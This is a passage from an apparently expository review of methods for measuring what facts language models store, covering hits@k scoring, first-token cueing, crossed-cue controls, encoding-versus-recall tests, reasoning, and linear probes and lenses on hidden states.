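Adding four examples with the same phrasing more than doubled the average accuracy. One likely reason is that the examples showed the model what kind of answer the test required. The model gave a one-word answer 92 percent of the time with the examples and 16 percent of the time without them. Low top-one accuracy can therefore result from the prompt, which supports Tao and colleagues' view that accuracy understates knowledge.

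Zhao and colleagues treat the "any phrasing" score as an approximate upper limit on the facts the model contains. But the score has the same weakness as a long list of tokens, because a model with a hundred or more attempts at a question has many chances to guess correctly.

Choosing the phrasing that scores best can also overstate what a model knows. Cao and colleagues found that BERT-large named the correct place of work 11 percent of the time after "used to work in", but 40 percent of the time after "was born in". The second phrasing is about birthplace, but it scored better because the places BERT tends to name after it happen to be common answers in the test. Researchers should therefore choose the phrasings in advance and report the average, or require an answer to rank high under most of them.

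Each score also needs a prior-only baseline with the same candidates and the same k. The baseline's answer counts should come from separate data. The DBpedia questions that Tao and colleagues used have only about 23 questions per template, so a baseline that took its five guesses from the answers to those same questions would get a hits@5 of about 22 percent even if all 23 answers were different.

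A model can give certain answers high probability whatever the subject is, and these may differ from the most common answers in the data. Cao and colleagues measured this bias by hiding the subject and using BERT to fill in the answer after "[blank] was born in". In more than half of the relations, the resulting probabilities correlated strongly with BERT's predictions when the subject was included. On their test set, where each answer was equally frequent, BERT still predicted the answers it was biased toward, and its accuracy was 16.5 percent, compared with 30.4 percent on the original LAMA questions.

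In the last step, the researchers replace the subject of each question with another of the same type but keep the original answer as the target, so "Canberra" might be the target for a question about Brazil. They then compute hits@k again. If the subject doesn't affect the model's predictions, the two scores will be about the same. If the score is 60 percent with the real subjects and 52 percent with the swapped ones, only 8 points depend on which subject the question names.

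Even those 8 points could come from clues in the names, because a model can guess the correct answer and rank it first. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, completes correctly. They judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on shortcuts, such as guessing from a Swedish-sounding name, and that 365 were about subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized the fact.

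To isolate such guesses, Saynova and colleagues used invented subjects, about which there was no fact to know. They collected more than 8,000 cases in which GPT-2 XL ranked the same answer in its top three under at least five phrasings. Invented subjects also allow a stricter version of the swap. If a model ranks "Sweden" just as high for an invented person with a Swedish-sounding name as for the author Astrid Lindgren, its correct answer about Lindgren isn't evidence that it has stored her birthplace.

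## Can the model itself be brought to give an answer it ranked below first?

The filter that skips "unsure" recovered only a small part of the gap, but it always chose the model's highest-ranked remaining token. A more direct test is to give the model the beginning of the correct answer and see whether it can finish it. Sok and colleagues tried this with language models, much as people with a word on the tip of their tongue often recall it once they hear its first sound.

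### Supplying the first token

The researchers' method, First-Token Cueing, starts with a prompt that contains an instruction to answer directly, five example questions with answers, and the question itself. They then add the first token of the correct answer as though the model had already written it, and the model continues from there by greedy decoding. If the answer is "Charles Darwin", the cue might be "Charles", and the model has to produce "Darwin" itself.

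Sok and colleagues ran this on 16 models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, using English trivia questions and questions that people had typed into Google. When an answer is only one token long, the cue is the whole answer, so the main results leave those questions out. About 12,000 questions remain for each model. Here are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Errors without the cue | Errors the cue corrected | Correct answers the cue spoiled |
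|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 10,875 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5,936 | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,628 | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 3,058 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 4,006 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The share was lowest for the three least accurate models and between 40 and 49 percent for the other 13, which came from all three families. Larger models made fewer errors, but beyond the smallest sizes the cue corrected about the same share of errors.

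Other ways of starting the response didn't help. A random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 23 points on average. As a stricter test, the researchers gave two Llama models the wrong token each had ranked highest. On trivia questions, this lowered Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy from 66 to 52 percent, while the correct token raised it to 86 percent. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed that model's accuracy by less than one point.

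### Rank and recovery

Sok and colleagues also sorted the errors by how high the correct first token had ranked before they supplied it. These figures are averages over the 16 models:

| Rank of the correct first token | Errors at this rank that the cue corrected | Share of all errors at this rank | Share of all errors corrected at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 7% | under 1% |
| 2–5 | 66% | 22% | 14% |
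| 6–50 | 51% | 30% | 15% |
| 51–1,000 | 38% | 27% | 10% |
| Below 1,000 | 30% | 14% | 4% |

When the correct token ranked first, the model had started correctly and made its mistake later, so the cue changed nothing. The few corrections in these cases probably come from small differences between runs.

In the other rows, rank predicts recovery well. The cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors when the correct token ranked second to fifth, and under a third when it ranked below the top thousand. A high rank is therefore a useful sign that the model can complete the answer, but not proof, because about a third of the answers stayed wrong even in the most favorable group.

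The recoveries at low ranks are a problem for hits@k as a measure of what a model has stored. The last column of the table is approximate because it is the product of the previous two, which are averages over models. It adds up to about 44 percent of all errors, with only about 14 points from ranks 2 to 5. So for about two-thirds of the corrected errors, the right first token was outside the top five, where a hits@5 test based on first tokens would count a miss.

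An answer may rank low because of its wording. The cue uses the dataset's preferred form of the answer, while the model may assign more probability to another form or split it among several. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined cases where a model gave the correct answer substantial probability but produced a wrong one, which larger models did more often. These cases differed from comparable correct responses mainly in how the model divided that probability among different ways of writing the correct answer.

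A correct answer can also stay highly ranked while the model's accuracy falls. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training on example answers reduced a model's accuracy on trivia questions from 63.1 to 43.8 percent, but the first token of the correct answer stayed near the top of the ranking.

A less favorable explanation for the recoveries at low ranks is that the cue itself contains more information there. A token to which the model gave probability *p* supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 2 bits if *p* is one in four and about 13 bits if *p* is one in 10,000. Picking one of 200 capitals takes only 7.6 bits, so an improbable first token can nearly determine the answer by itself.

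### Does the cue give the answer away?

Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after hearing that it starts with "P". Sok and colleagues raise the objection that cues could help a model guess in the same way, and some of their results suggest that they partly do. For Qwen-2.5 72B, one-character cues added 8 points of accuracy, while cues of four or more characters added 17. Cues also helped much less in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, than in English or Spanish.

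Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, ran into the same difficulty with vocabulary. They gave six models definitions, asked for the words, and collected the cases where a model failed all 21 attempts. When they added the word's first letter to the prompt and gave the model 20 more attempts, the right English word appeared in 61.6 percent of these cases. Without the letter, it appeared in 11.2 percent, and with a wrong letter, in 4.8 percent. But they couldn't tell whether the letter had helped the models retrieve a word or narrowed a search for words that fit the definition.

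Xia and colleagues also tried the method on 300 items outside vocabulary, including arithmetic, and it recovered only 2 percent, far below the rate for First-Token Cueing. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a single letter often gives less information than a token and the model had already missed these items in 21 attempts. Still, the low figure is a reason not to assume that a small hint will recover every kind of fact.

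If the cue recovered answers in the trivia experiment by giving them away, it should help most when its token begins only one answer in the dataset. Sok and colleagues checked this on two Llama models. They took each model's most probable first tokens, which together account for 95 percent of the probability, and let the model complete an answer from each. They counted a question as solved if any of these answers was correct.

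On questions where the correct start wasn't among the leading tokens, the cue beat this idealized search by about 8 points when its token was unique to one answer, by 10 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers shared the token, and by about 1 point when more than 20 did. The advantage was largest when the cue still left several possible answers, so it is hard to explain only by the cue giving the answer away. However, the number of answers in a dataset that share a token only roughly indicates how many possibilities the model had to separate.

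### The crossed-cue control

The main reply to the objection is an experiment that swaps cues between questions. For example, one question might ask for the host city of the 1900 Olympics (Paris) and another for the 1948 host (London). Each question is tried with both "P" and "L" as the start of the answer, so each cue is right for one question and wrong for the other. The model should be more confident after the correct cue if it has stored the answer, but about equally confident after either cue if the cues only narrow the options.

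Sok and colleagues used only questions where the correct start was missing from the model's leading first tokens, because giveaways are the most likely explanation for those questions. Both questions in a pair had the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. In the main comparison, the model also had to have given the two starts probabilities within a factor of about 2.7 of each other. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities were, averaged over the tokens it added.

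| Model | Questions | More confident after the correct start | Accuracy with no cue | Accuracy with the more confident start | Accuracy with the correct start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

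All four models scored above the 50 percent expected by chance in the third column, so they could distinguish correct starts from wrong ones to some extent. Choosing the answer that the model continued more confidently raised accuracy by between a third and two-thirds as much as supplying the correct start did.

Confidence is the right measure to compare here because a changed answer is weak evidence of knowledge. The models abandoned their original answers on 60 to 83 percent of the questions after a correct start, and on 63 to 89 percent after a wrong one.

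The effect is clear but modest. If a model always favored the correct start when it had the fact and favored either start at random when it didn't, a score of 66.7 percent would mean that it had the fact for a third of these questions, and 60 percent would mean a fifth.

The control also does not fully rule out educated guesses. A model that has learned that a composer was Italian, but not his name, might continue "Gius" more confidently than "Wolf". Matching the probabilities of the two starts should remove much of this advantage, but perhaps not all. When the researchers matched Llama-3.1 8B's questions by narrower types, such as city instead of place, the share of pairs that favored the correct cues fell only from 72.2 to 68.8 percent.

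### Searching for the start without the answer

In practice, someone who doesn't know an answer can't supply its first token, so Sok and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1 8B could find the right first token by trying many. For each of the 26 letters and 10 digits, they took the most probable token beginning with that character and let the model complete an answer. They then chose among the 36 answers using only the model's probabilities.

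| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |
| Most probable of the 36 answers | 52.2% |
| Beam search (extends the eight most probable partial answers in parallel) | 53.0% |
| Best of the 36 answers, chosen with the answer key | 64.2% |
| Correct first token supplied | 64.9% |

The 36 answers included a correct one about as often as cueing produced one, but choosing among them by the model's probabilities improved accuracy by only about 2 points over greedy decoding. When the model's own first character was wrong, the correct character led to a more confident continuation than the typical alternative 83 percent of the time, but to a more confident one than the model's own choice only 40 percent of the time.

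So a list of candidates and the model's confidence in each are not enough to recover most of these answers. The missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as a document search or possibly the hidden states. Cueing doesn't show that the hidden states for the question alone contain it, because adding a cue produces new hidden states, and the fact may appear only in those.

### Training the model to rank the answer first

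The search gained little because the model usually ranked its own wrong answers higher, and training can change that ranking. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded correct answers to factual questions and removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in training. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions from Google searches rose from 30 to 46 percent without any cue. Across three models and three sets of questions, the average relative gain was about 27 percent.

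The gains depended on how often the model had produced the correct answer before the training, when Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question. Among the questions it first got wrong, the trained model correctly answered about 52 percent of those where the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6 to 13 percent of those where it had never appeared. Some correct answers in the second group may be lucky guesses, but the result fits the recoveries at very low ranks, which also involved answers that seemed absent from the output.

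Reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions on which the models began at around 4 or 5 percent. It also changes the model, so its success elsewhere doesn't show that a reader could have recovered the same facts from the original model's hidden states.

### Encoding and recall

None of these methods can recover a fact that the model never stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tries to distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to produce. It tested 13 models (four Gemini models, five GPT models and four sizes of Gemma 3) on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

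The study counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a setting that resembles its training data. The researchers took a Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words long, and cut it off just before the answer. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders, and stops at "along with bassist". In one task, the model continued the text. In the other, it answered a direct question about the bassist, with the earlier text still in the prompt. The model attempted each task eight times, and the fact counted as encoded if it named Bobby Paterson in more than half of its gradable responses on either task.

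A fact counted as known only if the model could answer four short questions without the passage, again getting each right more than half the time. Two of the questions asked for the bassist in different words, and two asked for the band.

By these definitions, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all of the facts but failed to recall roughly three in ten directly. Smaller models had encoded far fewer. In the Gemma 3 family, 85 percent of the facts were missing from the 1-billion-parameter model and 23 percent from the 27-billion-parameter one.

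Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded facts from the most-visited pages and 63.3 percent of those from the least-visited.

Reversing a question also made recall harder for nearly every model. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, such as asking for a band's bassist, and 74 percent when the question was reversed, such as asking for the bassist's band. But when the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could often recognize an answer they failed to produce.

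The definitions account for some of the gap between encoding and recall. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it has to pass all four to count as knowing it. If it passed each test independently with probability 0.9, it would encode 99 percent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know only 66 percent (0.9⁴). Real results aren't independent, since a model that can answer one phrasing can usually answer the other, so the true effect is smaller. The comparison between directions is fairer because each direction has two questions.

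The test of encoding also uses only the models' answers, not their hidden states, partly so that the researchers could include Gemini and GPT models, whose internals are closed to outsiders. The passage may contain clues that help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers. A model that succeeds with the passage may still fail to retrieve the fact when it processes the short question, and then the fact could not be extracted from the hidden states of that run.

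### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, doing so let models trained for reasoning recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall only 11 to 12 percent of the facts.

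The gains were largest where recall had been weakest. GPT-5, for instance, gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. These models also gave the correct answer more consistently when asked the same question repeatedly, which wouldn't happen if reasoning just made their guesses more varied. Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, found more correct answers but became less consistent.

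Reasoning can help a model answer even a question like "Where did Oasis play their first show?", which has no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons, the first of which is extra computation. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length mattered.

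The model also states related facts as it reasons. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This short list produced most of the benefit of the full reasoning. But the model sometimes invented facts, and when it did, its final answer was much more likely to be wrong.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve that reasoning.

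Reasoning and cueing recover many of the same answers. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B reason through each question 16 times. At least one attempt was correct for 77 percent of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59 percent of all errors. They take this as a sign that the model had stored those facts. Getting at least one of 16 attempts right is weaker evidence than completing a Wikipedia passage correctly in most attempts, because the model has many chances to guess, and picking out the correct answer still requires the answer key.

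## How do probes read facts from hidden states?

Cueing, further training and written reasoning all change what a model computes. A probe only reads the hidden states from an ordinary run, so it tests more directly whether they contain the fact.

### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to read people's birthplaces from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, each of which has 4,096 numbers. They list 1,000 people with their cities of birth and put each name into the same unfinished sentence, as in "Marie Curie was born in".

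They then choose a token whose hidden state to read. At "in", the model is about to predict the city, so anything it has retrieved should be available there. They could also read the last token of the name. The model hasn't yet processed "was born in", so the state can't depend on which fact the sentence is about, but it may contain many facts about Curie. The best layer is hard to guess, so researchers usually save the states from every layer and train a separate probe on each.

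Next, researchers split the people into a training group, a small group for choosing the layer, and a test group. Choosing the layer on the test group would inflate the result, because the best of 32 layers may score well there partly by luck. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, put 65, 15 and 20 percent of their subjects in the three groups. Their probe read the hidden states of a subject's name and predicted what share of questions about that subject the model would answer correctly. Across six models, its predictions correlated with the actual shares at 0.58 to 0.68. A name's hidden states contain information about how much the model knows about the subject, but this probe doesn't recover individual facts.

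Each person belongs in only one group, even if the test covers different facts, because a probe trained on Curie's native language has already learned something about her birthplace.

A linear probe is a single formula:

p = softmax(*W h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *W* has a row of 4,096 weights for each city, and *b* has one number for each city. A city's score is its row of *W* multiplied by *h*, plus its number from *b*. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the right cities more probable.

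With 100 cities, this probe has about 410,000 parameters but is trained on fewer than 1,000 people, so only its accuracy on people outside the training set is meaningful. That accuracy must still be compared with the prior-only baseline.

### Producing an answer and scoring one

The birthplace probe is an answer-producing probe. It takes a hidden state as input and outputs a city. It can output only cities in its training labels, so if nobody in the training group was born in Ulm, it will get Albert Einstein's birthplace wrong.

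An answer-scoring probe works on a question with a candidate already filled in. The model reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and the probe turns the resulting hidden state into one score:

s = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training pushes this score toward 1 for true statements and toward 0 for false ones.

Someone has to suggest "Warsaw" before this probe can assess it. The model has also read "Warsaw" by the time it produces the hidden state, and models can often recognize an answer that they fail to produce. A high score shows that the states for true and false statements differ, but not that the state for the question alone contains the answer. Gekhman and colleagues used this kind of probe to identify answers that had never appeared in 1,000 attempts.

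If researchers have a complete list of possible answers, they can use a probe to score each one and choose the highest. But a probe that is good at comparing two candidates may be poor at choosing from 200. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the right answer outscores a single wrong one 95 percent of the time. It will outscore all of four wrong answers about 85 percent of the time, but all of 199 only about a third of the time.

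Only a probe that produces the answer itself shows that a fact can be extracted without a list of candidates. Such a probe still learns from its training labels what kind of answer to produce.

### Following the answer through the layers

Lenses can also rank answers, and they need no labeled facts. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, give the formulas for the two main kinds. The logit lens treats a middle layer as though it were the last one:

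logits = *U* · norm(*h*)

*U* is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its final multiplication. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

logits = *U* · norm(*A h* + *b*)

Researchers train *A* and *b* on ordinary text to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The correction is useful because middle layers may encode information differently from the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older model, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21 and the logit lens did not.

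Trained lenses were long limited to models of at most 20 billion parameters because they took so many resources to train. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) reduced those requirements enough to train 482 lenses on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Gupta and colleagues used tuned lenses to track answers through the layers of four models. In the early layers, the top-ranked token was usually a very common one like "the". At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than three-quarters of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, and about 80 percent of those early predictions had changed by the last layer.

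Facts appeared much later. The researchers recorded the earliest layer at which each token of a correct answer reached a given rank. One-token answers emerged on average around layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. For longer answers, the first token emerged around layer 25 in both models, but the later tokens needed fewer layers. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first, second and third tokens emerged around layers 27, 20 and 12.

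These figures cover only questions the models answered correctly. When a model was wrong, Gupta and colleagues tracked its wrong answer, so their results don't show whether the right answer ranked near the top in an earlier layer.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined such failures in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, a different paper from the cueing study with the same main title. They tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and tracked the first token of the correct answer through the middle layers. They called the token readable if its highest probability in those layers exceeded that of every decoy, with up to eight decoys taken from the answers to other questions of the same kind. With eight decoys, chance alone would produce this about one time in nine. A substantial fraction of the failures were readable with a logit lens,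 with a tuned lens and with a trained probe. But this is a scoring test, since the researchers supplied both the correct token and the decoys.

They also edited the final hidden state to give the correct first token as much support as it typically had when the model answered correctly. In most models, this moved the token to first place in most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. The edit also requires knowing the answer in advance.

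Another problem with using a lens to read a lost fact is deciding which layer to trust. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, so a lens may rank the right answer first for a few layers, but it may do the same for several wrong answers. Counting a fact as recovered if it ranks first at any layer effectively gives the model dozens of guesses.

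The other problem is specific to the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output. Pettyjohn and colleagues report a warning that this training can make it miss what a middle layer represents. When the model's final answer is wrong, a tuned lens that matched the output perfectly would give the same wrong answer.

### A probe that can name any token

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, built an answer-producing probe that isn't limited to the answers in its training labels. It predicts a vector instead of choosing from a list:

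*v* = *W h* + *b*

training error = 1 − cos(*v*, *u*)

Here *h* is the hidden state of the subject's name, and *u* is the unembedding matrix's vector for the first token of the correct answer. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In testing, the researchers ranked every token in the vocabulary by the cosine between its unembedding vector and *v*. Because the ranking covers the whole vocabulary, the probe can output a token that was never an answer in training, and a random guess would be right about once in 100,000 tries.

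The facts covered 4,610 people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages, with 42 relations such as city of birth, founding year and director. Anthropic's Claude compiled them, with instructions to prefer well-known subjects and to skip any subject if it was unsure of a single fact. The researchers trained a separate probe for each relation and layer on 80 percent of the subjects and tested it on the others. These are the hits@1 scores at the best layer, averaged over the relations in each category:

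| Model | People | Companies | Buildings | Films | Programming languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

A linear probe can often predict an attribute of a famous subject from the hidden state of the subject's name. The accuracy scores are slightly too high because the same held-out subjects were used to choose the best layer and to measure its accuracy. A correct first token also doesn't guarantee that the full answer is correct.

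The paper gives hits@10 only as curves for the people category. These rise through the middle layers and then level off, as hits@1 does. The paper also gives the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so first place counts as 1, second as 0.5 and tenth as 0.1. For Qwen3-14B on people, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.707 and hits@1 was 0.659. The questions the probe missed therefore added only 0.048 to the mean reciprocal rank, so the right answer ranked second on at most 10 percent of questions.

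To check that the results didn't depend on Claude's choice of facts, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikipedia text to facts in the Wikidata database:

| Model | Probe, hits@1 at the best layer | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The probe was three to four times as accurate as guessing. It did best on the languages a person speaks, at about 0.85, and worst on places of birth, at 0.30 to 0.40.

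However, this test included only facts for which the model ranked the correct first token in its top three. The model's own hits@3 was therefore 100 percent, while the probe was right on a little over half of the questions. The scores also combine facts that the model ranked first with facts it ranked second or third. The combined score could be high even if the probe failed on the lower-ranked facts, and only success on those would show that it can recover answers the model doesn't rank first.

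A probe can also miss facts that a model has certainly stored. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a tiny language model on sentences stating the facts in their dataset until it completed 99.4 percent of the sentences correctly. On subjects absent from the probe's training, hits@1 was 0.71 when the probe read the vectors for the subject's name before the model's single layer and 0.52 when it read them afterward. In a similar experiment where every name and answer was a single token, hits@1 exceeded 0.97. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from how the tokenizer splits names and answers.

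### Why the right answer might rank third

The researchers' theory of how models store facts also suggests why a correct answer could rank just below first place. They propose that a subject's vector is roughly the sum of the vectors for its attributes, such as a person's city, occupation and language, and that a small part of the network selects the one needed to answer the question.

Researchers tested probes on one-layer models that had memorized random facts about 4,096 subjects. A probe can't guess random facts from a subject's name or from the most common answers, so if it succeeds on subjects it wasn't trained on, it must be reading something the model learned. When the vectors were large enough, a linear probe read the attributes of these new subjects almost perfectly.

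The researchers then made the vectors too small to hold everything. With 16 facts per subject and vectors of 48 numbers, the model answered 59 percent of questions correctly. In 84 percent of its errors, it gave another of the same subject's attributes, like answering a question about someone's employer with their birthplace. The correct answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

In that model, a high rank does reflect knowledge about the subject, but the right attribute is hard to select because the model has mixed several together. A reader given the expected type of answer might separate a city from an employer, though it would have more trouble separating two cities. Ravfogel and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether large pretrained models make errors in this way.

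### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe learns its task from the training examples instead of the hidden states. They studied whether probes could identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The vectors can't encode these random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them word by word.

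| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the largest would have done nearly as well at predicting meaningless labels. Its 97.3 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech in an accessible form.

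Random labels are less informative in tests of facts. Hewitt and Liang's probes could memorize because most of the test words also appeared in training. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that for a word absent from training, the best strategy on the control task is to guess the most frequent label. If a factual probe never trains on a test subject, memorizing random birthplaces won't help it. It could still guess from clues in names, such as a surname that sounds Italian. Shuffling the birthplaces removes the connection between names and answers, so the control probe can't use those clues, and we can't tell from its low score whether the real probe did.

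A control has to preserve the shortcut that a probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning tend to help more, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore also trains a control probe on labels that depend only on position, and measures how much better the real probe does.

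For facts, the control must keep the names and the answers but remove the model's knowledge. The randomized BERT that Zhong and colleagues used in 2021 does this. They were tuning prompts rather than training a probe, but tuning on example facts carries the same risk. Their classifier based only on the words in each name got 24.6 percent of the LAMA facts right, compared with 17.3 percent for always giving the most common answer. It got 62 percent right on questions about manufacturers, because names like "Chevrolet Impala" include the manufacturer.

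They then divided the facts into an easy set, which this classifier or a BERT retrained from randomized weights could predict, and a hard set of all the others:

| Prompts | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Tuned on example facts | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Tuning raised accuracy by 34 points on the easy facts and 9 points on the hard ones. The gain on the hard facts is better evidence that tuning uncovered knowledge in BERT, though other patterns in the training examples might account for some of it.

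The same concern applies to the probe of Ravfogel and colleagues. A baseline that always guesses the most common answer ignores names, but several of the relations they test are easy to guess from a name. For people, gender was among the easiest attributes to read. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model also scored 0.58 on people, not far below the 0.65 of a Llama model 16 times its size. Such a small gap would be surprising if the scores mostly measured stored facts.

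The results at layer 0, before the model has processed anything, roughly show how much the name alone contributes. For people, the mean reciprocal rank averaged 0.44 at layer 0 and 0.69 at the best layer, so nearly two-thirds of the score was available from the starting vectors of the name's tokens. This comparison could overstate the name's contribution, because the starting vector for a distinctive surname may already contain facts about its most famous bearer. It could also understate it, because the middle layers combine the pieces of a name, which could make guesses about nationality or language more accurate without any memory of the person.

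### Facts that a model has memorized but a probe can't read

Even a perfect probe fails if the model hasn't brought the fact into the hidden state. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, demonstrated this with small GPT-2-style models. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, plus the employer's city. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person and trained a model on the biographies until it reproduced their facts with over 99 percent accuracy.

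They then fed the biographies back into the model and trained nearly linear probes on its last layer, at the points just before each fact. The probes also slightly adjusted the model's input vectors. When the model was trained on only one biography of each person, with the facts always in the same order, the probe predicted the employer correctly about 2 percent of the time from earlier points in the text and 99.5 percent of the time from the point right before the employer's name.

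So the fact was in the weights, but the model retrieved it only after processing the sentences that had always come before it, not from the person's name alone. When the researchers trained a model on five biographies per person, with different wording and the sentences in random order, the probes could read all six facts with nearly 100 percent accuracy before the text had stated any of them.

The ability to answer questions changed in the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model further on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half:

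| Biographies of each person in the original training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, same wording but in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

Another set of probes read the hidden state after the model had processed only a person's name, and their accuracy closely tracked these scores. A larger model and more than 1,000 passes through the text didn't solve the problem when each person had only one biography.

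Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar contrast in their one-layer models. When they fixed the subjects' vectors at random values, the model could still memorize every fact, though with 16 relations it needed vectors about four times as large. But a linear probe on those vectors did no better than chance, because the facts were all in other parts of the network. So two models can answer the same questions perfectly even if a probe can read the facts from the subject's vector in only one of them.

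Modern language models train on far more varied text, in which a well-known person appears in thousands of different sentences. This variety may also make facts about lesser-known people easier to recover. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, and probes could read their facts more easily too. Adding text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, which suggests that the varied examples need to resemble the rare ones. Facts are therefore most likely to be stored but unreadable when they and other facts in the same kind of text each appeared in only one form during training.

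## Do hidden states hold more than the output probabilities?

A language model computes its output probabilities from its final hidden state, so the hidden states carry at least as much information about a fact as the output does. It is less clear whether a method that reads the hidden states can recover any more than the output provides. If it can't, the hidden states aren't needed, because the same facts could be recovered from the ranked answers and their probabilities.

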